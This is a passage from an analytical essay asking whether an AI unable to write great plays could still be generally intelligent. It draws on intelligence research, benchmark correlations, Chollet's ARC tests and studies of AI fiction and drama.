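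A similar hunch about chess turned out to be wrong. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any programs that could beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even at the time. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't talk about poetry or anything else, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter was unimpressed. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying that we learn nothing about how people play from Deep Blue's victory.

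That response is fair, but it implies that a machine can succeed without doing what people do. In 1979 someone could have made a table for chess like the one for *Macbeth*, listing planning, imagination, patience and insight into an opponent. It would have been a reasonable account of how grandmasters play, but a bad guide to what a machine needs. The *Macbeth* table could be wrong in the same way. If some method for writing great plays turned out to be as specialised as Deep Blue's method for chess, an AI could lack it and have everything else, just as a brilliant doctor may never have learned chess. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike playwriting.

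### What human test scores show

If human abilities always occurred together, we might expect the same of a machine built to imitate people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that students who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Their marks in French and English, for example, had a correlation of 0.67. He proposed that a common factor, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests.

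Krakauer separates *g* as a statistic from *g* as a cause. The statistic is well established, but it doesn't show that anyone has a single mechanism for being clever. Godfrey Thomson gave a rival explanation in 1916. If people had 100 small, unrelated abilities that all mattered equally, and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. Every test would then correlate with every other, so a general factor would appear in the statistics even though nobody had a general ability. Other researchers suggest that abilities help each other grow, as when reading improves vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

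Correlations come from differences between people, so they wouldn't reveal a learning mechanism that everyone had in exactly the same form. We therefore can't tell from Spearman's results whether a mind has one general mechanism or many small ones.

Even with a strong general factor (*g*), someone who is high in *g* can do badly on particular tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a person whose *g* is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2 percent, has about a 2.5 percent chance of scoring below average on a test that correlates 0.7 with *g*. Over 40 such tests, we should expect one below-average result.

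Some people have much larger differences between their abilities. A savant, in the usual sense, has a cognitive or developmental disability and at least one extraordinary skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, and people who can name the day of the week for any date over several centuries. They add that many autistic people dislike the label because it has encouraged a stereotype, and that the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses doesn't list savant syndrome.

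Savants show how much abilities can differ within one mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savants also challenge the assumption that high ability in one area tends to come with high ability in another. But a few exceptional people can't refute a tendency, since a correlation of 0.67 allows plenty of exceptions.

Schneider applies the idea to AI with her term "savant systems". She says language models such as ChatGPT would have to get worse at some things and better at others to match a normal adult.

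An AI that could do everything except write great plays would be the reverse of a typical savant, with one deficit among many great strengths. The nearest human cases are probably people with face blindness, who can't recognise their friends by sight, and people who are tone-deaf from birth and can't follow a tune. Many of them are otherwise perfectly capable. But recognising faces is a fairly specific job, and the brain has specialised areas for it. People haven't been writing plays long enough to have evolved anything similar. If an AI couldn't write great plays but could do everything else, the cause would have to be how its makers built or trained it.

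### Do AI abilities rise together?

Researchers have begun to run Spearman's analysis on AI, with models in place of students and benchmarks, or standard tests, in place of exams. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a similar result from 2024, in which one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation.

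Three analyses from 2026 found an even more dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from 156 models, and Krakauer used a much smaller set. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations, some of which were the same model at different settings.

| Analysis | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Variation on the first factor or component |
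|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The result depends on the choice of tests. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used more varied tests, including some of vision and computer use, and its first component captured only about half the variation. It also found a weak second component, named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Those models were good at carrying out long tasks with software, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

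The Epoch AI essay offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. A gap in playwriting would be surprising in the deep world, but in the contingent world it might only mean that nobody had worked on it, as in Ng's account of how models improve. The essay takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

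Part of the common factor is progress over time, because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component still explained 77 percent of the variation, down from 90 percent. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. With the trend removed, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the margin of error includes zero change.

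Krakauer also argues that AI is becoming more specialised, but neither piece of his evidence shows this. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, and for 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onwards, but the later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend. He also finds that, once he removes the general component, scores on different tests tend to move in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.24. With five tests that count about equally, removing what they share forces the remainders to cancel out, so the average correlation has to be close to −0.25 whether or not the models trade one skill for another.

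Neither Krakauer's battery nor Zhu's includes creative writing, so neither can show whether skill at it rises with the other abilities. Other studies suggest that it mostly does. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) reports a strong correlation between models' overall rankings on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and their rankings there for creative writing. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues compared three creative-writing benchmarks with a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.87 for the benchmark based on users' votes, 0.77 for another, and 0.47 for one in which models write short stories containing required elements.

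Models that are good at one kind of creative task also tend to be good at others. Beaty and colleagues tested 83 models in six areas, including stories, humour, figurative language and scientific ideas, and one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation. On a smaller set of tasks that people also did, creativity was more general in the models than in people. A model that was good at jokes and metaphors but very bad at stories would therefore be very unusual. Overall creativity correlated at 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.62 with a test of knowledge, so a model could be somewhat less creative than its other abilities would suggest.

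One ability does not seem to improve with general ability. Schapiro and colleagues also measured variety, meaning how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same open-ended request repeatedly. On one benchmark, variety had a correlation of −0.59 with general ability, so more capable models tended to repeat themselves more. On a second benchmark, which also takes quality into account, the correlation was weaker, at −0.32. GPT-5.4 had the top score on a test of listing ten nouns as different from each other as possible, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A playwright with that weakness might write one good play and then nine very similar ones, but the same weakness would also affect a novelist or an advertising agency.

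## Does the ability to learn matter more than the skills a system already has?

Two AIs might both write poor plays, though only one could learn to write good ones from a month of reading and working with directors. Some researchers therefore think a list of an AI's present skills is the wrong evidence of general intelligence. They would ask whether the AI could learn to write plays, and how much teaching it would need.

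*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known argument for this view. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can conclude that she is good at learning and could have learned many other things. We can't conclude this about a machine, because its developers can give it skill in two other ways. They can build in the knowledge, in which case the intelligence belongs to the engineers, as Block said of his lookup table. They can also keep adding training data.

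Chollet describes a simple system to show how far data alone can go. It stores past situations with the right response to each, and in a new situation it copies the response from the most similar one. It hardly generalises, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game. He thought the AI of 2019 had a similar weakness. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

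Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. If he is right, the AI's successes in medicine and law don't show that it is generally intelligent, and writing a great play wouldn't either.

### Skill and what it cost

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently it turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes this amount:

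skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, with more weight on the tasks we value more. The terms mean roughly the following:

- Skill is how well the system does the task after training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest method that worked in training has to change to work in the test. If the same method is good enough, the difficulty is zero.
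- Priors are how much of a solution the system already contained before training. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- Experience is the useful information that training provides and that is new to the system. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten lessons, the next 90 don't count. If a slow learner needs all 100, they all count.

The full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. No general method can calculate those lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a real AI.

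Suppose two AIs write equally good plays, but one needed to train on a million plays and the other on only 50. (A person who read a play every day for 50 years would get through about 18,000.) We can crudely measure priors and experience by the number of plays that would provide the same useful information. If both AIs started with priors worth 50 plays, their totals are 1,000,050 and 100, so the second AI is about 10,000 times as efficient.

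But the makers of the second AI might already have trained it on novels, film scripts and drama textbooks. If that training were equivalent to two million plays, the second AI's total would be 2,000,050, and the first AI would be about twice as efficient.

| Starting knowledge | Total for the million-play AI | Total for the fifty-play AI | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start with little | 1,000,050 | 100 | Fifty-play AI, by about 10,000 times |
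| Fifty-play AI starts with a great deal | 1,000,050 | 2,000,050 | Million-play AI, by about 2 times |

Language models start with a great deal of prior knowledge, so one that picks up a new form from a few examples isn't necessarily an efficient learner. Since fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

The example also assumes that both AIs face the same generalisation difficulty. Almost any new commission will resemble something that an AI has seen in a million plays, so the difficulty for that AI may be close to zero. A fair examiner would ask for something unusual, such as a family drama in which no two characters are on stage together.

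A task the AI can't learn adds nothing to its score. If the set contains a thousand tasks of equal value, an AI that can't learn to write great plays but is very good at learning the other 999 tasks loses little of its score. So Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, and thinks it makes no sense to ask simply whether a system has it.

François Chollet doesn't offer efficient learning as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that everything we mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That is enough for the playwriting case, because there we are looking for evidence about a capacity.

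### A slow learner who gets there

Chen and his co-authors would object that someone who took ten years to master chess is still a master. This is right about mastery, since a theatre that wants a good play has no reason to care how many plays the author had to read first.

Learning speed affects generality, because a slow learner will usually have a narrow range of skills. Someone who needs a year for each skill can learn 40 in a 40-year career, while someone who needs ten years can learn four. An AI can avoid this limit by practising on a scale no person could, as OpenAI's Dota program did, but only where practice is plentiful. A computer can run as many games as training requires and record who won each one, but nobody can generate a million great plays for an AI to learn from.

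The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, sees a similar limit in the reasoning models of early 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), these models could automate work in a domain if they already had enough knowledge of it and the domain provided exact feedback on whether an answer was correct. The paper argues that human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way.

If so, an AI that learns slowly but gets a lot of practice might look much like the one in the thought experiment. It would be superb wherever its makers could provide enough practice, and poor at writing great plays. But it would also struggle with new problems and with other work that has few good examples and vague feedback.

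### Games without instructions

Chollet designed his ARC tests to measure the ability to learn, without letting developers raise a system's score just by training it on more data. The first, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are all different, so memorising answers doesn't help.

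Developers can get around this by having a model invent and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, then training it on the correct solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the test.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or says how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

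Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that each game is solvable by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

To score well, an AI must also win without wasting actions. Its score on each level is the number of actions a typical successful human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. Thinking between actions doesn't count against it. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1 percent.

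When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, the highest of the four leading models tested, and the lowest score was 0.1 percent. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 percent. More recent results are in the foundation's ARC Prize results list and in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
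| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's best scores come from a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains from these two changes with an earlier model. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, but the second setup doesn't seem unfair, because human players remember their own reasoning.

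GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even once it could win the games. The model also invented a compact notation for recording the rules of each game and planning its moves.

A model can learn these games without any change to its underlying network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files on which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, with no training on the test games. But a person designed that method of note-taking, so scores like this partly reflect what the designers learned. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that other researchers' software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from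 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

The best scores still show that these AIs can work out unfamiliar rules and goals by experiment, often with less trial and error than people need. A new playwright does something similar when she tries to find out why an audience didn't laugh.

But a player can tell when she has won a game, and the rules stay the same from one attempt to the next, while the same play can succeed on Friday and fail on Saturday. To give people and machines a fair start, the test also leaves out language and culture, which make up most of a play. An AI could score 100 percent without being able to learn why an audience fears for a murderer. ARC Prize says that its games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new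 ideas, which would bring it closer to a playwright's work.

Learning from few actions can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Similarly, an AI might need only fifty plays to learn from, but use very expensive computation to think about each one. It would still be efficient by Chollet's formula, which measures information and doesn't include the cost of computing.

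### All or nothing

Chollet places general intelligence on a spectrum, but Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, that a system either has it or lacks it. The essay's main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Even quite simple machines can be Turing-complete, but a machine that falls just short can never do some of the computations that they can.

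Ruthenis thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, because we can keep forming new concepts and using them. We group chess moves into strategies, and we combine words and imagined events into scenes and plots, even though the rules of storytelling have little to do with those of grammar. The world is too big to fit in any mind, so every mind has to simplify it. No mind can know in advance which concepts it will need, so a system that can use only the kinds of concept it already has will eventually get stuck.

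On this view, a general intelligence wouldn't lack one isolated ability. Ruthenis says that an AGI that could engineer nanotechnology but couldn't deceive anyone would be like one that could drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that could learn to write novels but not plays sounds equally odd. If it still couldn't write plays after good teaching, Ruthenis would presumably suspect that it had never been general and had only a vast stock of ready-made methods. Ruthenis describes the language models of the time this way. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. Ruthenis takes this to show only that the model has a slot for a variable's name and can fill it with a name it has never seen.

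Even this strict view leaves room for a gap, because Ruthenis allows that a mind could have the general ability but give it few resources or let old habits override it. From the outside, such a mind would be very hard to tell from one without the ability. So even if generality is all or nothing, the AI's bad plays can't settle whether it is generally intelligent.

Commenters who think generality comes in degrees accept that there may be a threshold, but put it very low. They say that ordinary computers crossed it decades ago, that adding planning programs produced no sudden leap, and that progress came from gradually accumulating better knowledge and methods. They suspect humans pulled ahead of other animals in much the same way, once language let each generation build on the last.

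Ruthenis answers that a universal machine must also be able to plan with a new concept as soon as it has one. People who had forgotten noughts and crosses could hear the rules, think for an hour and then easily beat an opponent who moved at random, without any practice games. The reply is that other animals also form concepts and plan with them, but nobody can explain the rules of a game to those animals.

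I find the case that general intelligence comes in degrees more persuasive, at least for playwriting. We can predict little about what a mind will learn in practice from the fact that it could learn anything given unlimited time and memory. Shakespeare took the story of *Macbeth* from a history book and his verse form from earlier poets. A mind equally able to learn anything, but born ten thousand years earlier, would have had to invent both, along with the theatre. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which builds on Chollet's definition, also treats general intelligence as a scale.

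GPT-6 Astra's ability to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 rose by degrees as it did more thinking. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5 percent at its "low" reasoning setting, 38.6 percent at "medium", 54.8 percent at "high" and 62.7 percent at its maximum. Scores across models might seem to support the idea of a threshold instead. Of nine models with scores that ARC Prize dates between early October and mid-November 2026, four scored above 97 percent and five below 6 percent, but the gap between the two groups depends partly on the setup.

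### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast an AI adapts instead of asking whether it is general. They argue that we are specialists who feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. Walking seems easier to us than chess only because our ancestors needed to walk. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

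They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because the list of possible skills is endless.

They also answer Hassabis's charge, which Elon Musk endorsed, that their side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They reply that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but Hassabis had already accepted that finite systems must specialise. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether the range of problems humans can handle is wide enough to call general.

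The playwriting gap still matters if we give up the word "general". Their definition excludes an AI that can't learn to write better plays than Shakespeare, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI set. Elsewhere in the paper, they require only that the AI can learn anything *important* that people do. The answer would then depend on whether great plays are important, and the paper leaves open how to judge importance.

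If a test measures only learning speed, developers can again get a good score by training the system heavily beforehand. An AI that has already trained on a million plays might adapt to a new commission in minutes. Chollet's formula avoids this by taking into account what the system started with.

Goldfeder and his co-authors don't expect one system to learn everything, though. They think different AIs should fold proteins and do laundry, and they would combine specialists where necessary. They could therefore accept an AI that leaves writing great plays to another system.

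### Teaching the AI to write plays

If the AI's makers left every play out of its training, its bad plays are almost no evidence of how well it learns. Playwriting would then be an unusually good test of its ability to learn, because it is the one skill its makers haven't tried to train. An examiner could give it fifty plays, let it decide what to practise, have actors read its drafts aloud and compare its progress with that of human beginners. Learning to write good plays this way would be better evidence of general intelligence than writing them from the start. The evidence would be weaker if the AI had already read a million novels, which would have taught it a lot about plot and dialogue.

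The AI would have to do most of the learning itself. By Chollet's reasoning, if engineers spent a year choosing plays, designing exercises and retraining the AI, much of the intelligence behind the result would be theirs. One practical way to handle this is to limit outside help, as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet.

The other AI has had all this help and still can't learn to write great plays. How much that counts against its general intelligence depends on where its progress stops. Chollet distinguishes a system's efficiency from its potential, which is the highest skill it can reach with the best possible teaching. If the AI's limit is competent plays, it is no worse than most playwrights. If it still can't write a coherent scene after reading fifty plays and being told what was wrong with each draft, its failure is much stronger evidence against general intelligence.

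We would then want to test it on other things its makers hadn't prepared it for, such as an invented board game or an unfamiliar style of cooking. If it learned those as easily as a person does, its weakness would seem to be limited to plays. If it couldn't learn them either, its makers had probably trained it in each of its other skills separately.

No examiner can be certain that the AI will never learn to write good plays, since reading another thousand might be enough. If it learned after reading a million, it would have gained the missing skill, like the chess master who took ten years. But we would still have little reason to expect it to learn a new art form that had only fifty examples.

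## How well does AI write plays and other literature now?

Like the imagined AI, the best AI systems of late 2026 are much stronger at mathematics than at literature. In October, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an old question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. No AI-written play has a comparable reputation.

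It is also much easier to tell whether an AI has succeeded at mathematics than at literature. The Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step, but no program can check whether a tragedy is good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They are mainly interested in whether AI can automate AI research. Most tests of this use verifiable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly. But when leading AI agents had to do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. These are first results, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

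If they are right, real AI is strong where somebody can check the answer and weaker at many kinds of open-ended work, probably including writing plays, whereas the imagined AI fails only at writing great plays. Open-ended tasks may still be learnable. An AI can learn a good deal about prose from good examples, even if no program can mark its work.

### A page in someone else's style

The most detailed comparison of human and AI literary writing is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Virginia Woolf. The writers received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and detailed instructions for the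 excerpt's content, and they could take as long as they liked.

The AI excerpts came from two methods:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same samples and instructions as the human writers.
- **Fine-tuning**, which is further training that changes the model itself. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained 30 versions of GPT-4o, one per author, to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the original passages on which they had based the test.

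The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They read one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also read the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style.

| Method and judges | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
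|---|---|---|
| Prompting, expert writers | 0.16 (29% chose AI) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Prompting, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuning, expert writers | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuning, general readers | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The first figure in each cell is an odds ratio, and a value above 1 means judges preferred the AI. Odds ratios can make a preference seem stronger than it is. If judges choose the AI 74 percent of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. The researchers report the percentages for fine-tuning, and the approximate percentages for prompting come from the same arithmetic.

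The experts preferred the human writers' work until the AI was fine-tuned, and then they preferred the AI's. Their preference on quality was fairly small, though, and the AI was competing with talented writers near the start of their careers, not with the authors it was imitating. The study therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can sound more like Rushdie for a page than a promising young novelist can, but not that it can write as well as Rushdie.

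Part of the improvement came from removing habits typical of AI writing. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the excerpts that the detector rated most AI-like, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara's complaint that ChatGPT's voice is polite and predictable, while great characters and plots are not. So training GPT-4o to be an agreeable assistant may have hidden some of its literary ability.

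Each fine-tuned model also learned to imitate only one author, so together they look like a small version of the collection of narrow skills that sceptics suspect is behind an AI's successes. People had decided what would happen in every excerpt. But training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81 per author, and models trained on longer bodies of work did no better. A skill that takes so little extra training probably depends heavily on what the model had already learned.

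*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 percent of cases when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI's writing in 62 percent of cases after it was fine-tuned. The paper seems to draw on the same 28 writers and 50 authors, so it isn't independent confirmation. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the poor results from prompting are weak evidence of what current models can do.

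In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a larger but less controlled test, a blind quiz that compared human and AI passages. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54 percent preferred the AI's. FlowingData (2026) pointed out that the passages were short and isolated, so they didn't require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers for now. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) added that an AI, Claude, had chosen the human passages before writing its own versions, and that some of its choices weren't especially good. The small preference for the AI could easily depend on which human passages were chosen.

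### Stories that repeat themselves

Studies of longer AI fiction find more weaknesses. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that AI-generated literature is "both shallow and narrow". When professional writers assessed stories with a set of creativity tests, the AI's stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as stories by successful professional authors. AI also reuses plot elements from one attempt to the next, while human writers rarely reuse each other's plots. Larger models sometimes wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

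Most of these findings date from 2024 and 2025, so better models may already write somewhat less shallowly. The narrowness looks harder to fix, because in the 2026 tests by Schapiro and colleagues, more capable models tended to repeat themselves more. Someone who read only one AI story might not notice the repetition.

*DramaBench* (2025) comes closer to playwriting. It had eight models continue 1,103 drama scripts, used a language model to label the results, and compared the models on six aspects of the writing. GPT-5.2 was the most robust, Qwen3-Max had the most emotional depth, and Gemini 3 Pro handled conflict best. These rankings compare the models with each other, not with human dramatists. The models also started with characters and situations that someone else had invented. On some aspects the language model's labels agreed only weakly with people's, and the paper recommends a larger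 study with human judges.

### A new comedy for Molière

Theatres have staged AI-written scripts for several years. *Performing the Post-Anthropocene* (2023) discusses *AI: When a Robot Writes a Play*, a 2021 production whose promoters called it the first play written by AI. In *Towards the Artificially Intelligent Playwright*, Chamayou-Douglas experimented with ChatGPT and judged that it couldn't yet write a play up to human standard without help.

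The most ambitious recent attempt is *L'Astrologue ou les Faux Présages* ("The Astrologer, or False Omens"), which a company from Sorbonne University performed at the Royal Opera of Versailles on 5 and 6 May 2026. It is the comedy Molière might have written if he hadn't died in 1673. Black Belt News Network compares his place in French culture to Shakespeare's in the English-speaking world, so the project's goal was about as ambitious as writing the great plays in the thought experiment. In the play, Géronte, who believes everything his astrologer tells him, plans to marry his daughter to his wigmaker, and her clever maid sets out to stop the wedding. The 90-minute play has three acts and 18 scenes.

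Sorbonne Université's press kit, *L'Astrologue ou les Faux Présages* (2026), states that no human wrote a word of the play, but that people guided, tested, questioned and reread every sentence. Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral AI, generated the text. According to the university's *Molière Ex Machina*, the team tried training the AI on seventeenth-century texts and giving it extracts from Molière's plays, but got the best results by talking to it. The scholars and artists proposed situations, explained why particular lines didn't work, suggested Molière's comic devices and asked for new versions.

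Gauthier Vernier of Obvious, the artist trio that operated the AI, says in La Brèche's *L'IA générative ou l'art du théâtre sur commande* (2026) that there were 20,000 exchanges. That is about 1,100 per scene, or more than 200 per minute on stage. The AI suggested the title, but the press kit credits the text to five people. The university calls the result "Not a play written by AI, but a play co-written with it". That seems right, because people who reject hundreds of versions of a scene, and explain why each time, have shaped it a great deal without writing any of it. Al Majalla's *The strange loop of artificial creation* calls this "hidden labour".

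The project shows that an AI can write every sentence of a 90-minute comedy that actors can perform. It doesn't show how good the play would have been without the experts. They did the checking, which was also the hardest step for the imagined AI when it tried to pick out the great plays among a million of its own. The team could have separated the AI's contribution from the experts' by also staging a second play that the AI wrote without notes.

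The reviews that La Brèche quotes were enthusiastic. *Télérama* credited the show with bringing Molière back to life, and *20 Minutes* found the imitation striking and almost disconcerting. La Brèche itself is more sceptical, and says the play raises serious artistic and ethical questions. The critics were also reviewing a production that nearly a hundred people had worked on, with handmade costumes, painted sets, a band of violins and actors trained in seventeenth-century declamation. The press kit describes the audience for the premiere as project staff, partners, patrons, and university employees and students. Everyone knew that AI had written the words. The quoted reviews praise how much they sound like Molière, but none says that the play is as good as *Tartuffe*.

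### Why Shakespeare's level is hard to test

Readers' preferences between short poems are probably a poor measure of literary greatness. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. According to the study's title, AI-generated poetry was indistinguishable from human-written poetry and was rated more favourably. Shakespeare was among the human poets, but hardly anyone concluded that the AI of the time was a better poet than he was.

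General readers don't agree with each other much either. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, agreement was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. On the fine-tuned excerpts, it was 0.67 and 0.12. The general readers' average preference is real, but two of them judging the same pair of excerpts agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

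The judges' explanations for their choices help account for the difference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and what the imagery and syntax contributed to the meaning. That is a reason to prefer experts for judging whether AI writes at Shakespeare's level. But experts may change their criteria after learning which excerpts AI wrote, which makes it harder for them to settle the question. When the researchers told 21 of the writers in interviews that they had preferred AI excerpts, many lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to value writing for its process and intention rather than its quality.

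Length is another obstacle. A 450-word excerpt is about a fortieth of *Macbeth*, one of Shakespeare's shortest plays. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend short excerpts by arguing that a longer work has to sustain the same voice and quality throughout. An excerpt is therefore a good way to detect failure, since an author who can't write one good page can't write a good play, but it is a much weaker test of success. Someone reading a single page can't tell whether the blood that Lady Macbeth washes off in Act 2 will return in Act 5. The researchers say that the models they tested couldn't sustain plot, theme and quality together over thousands of words, though they expected later models to manage it.

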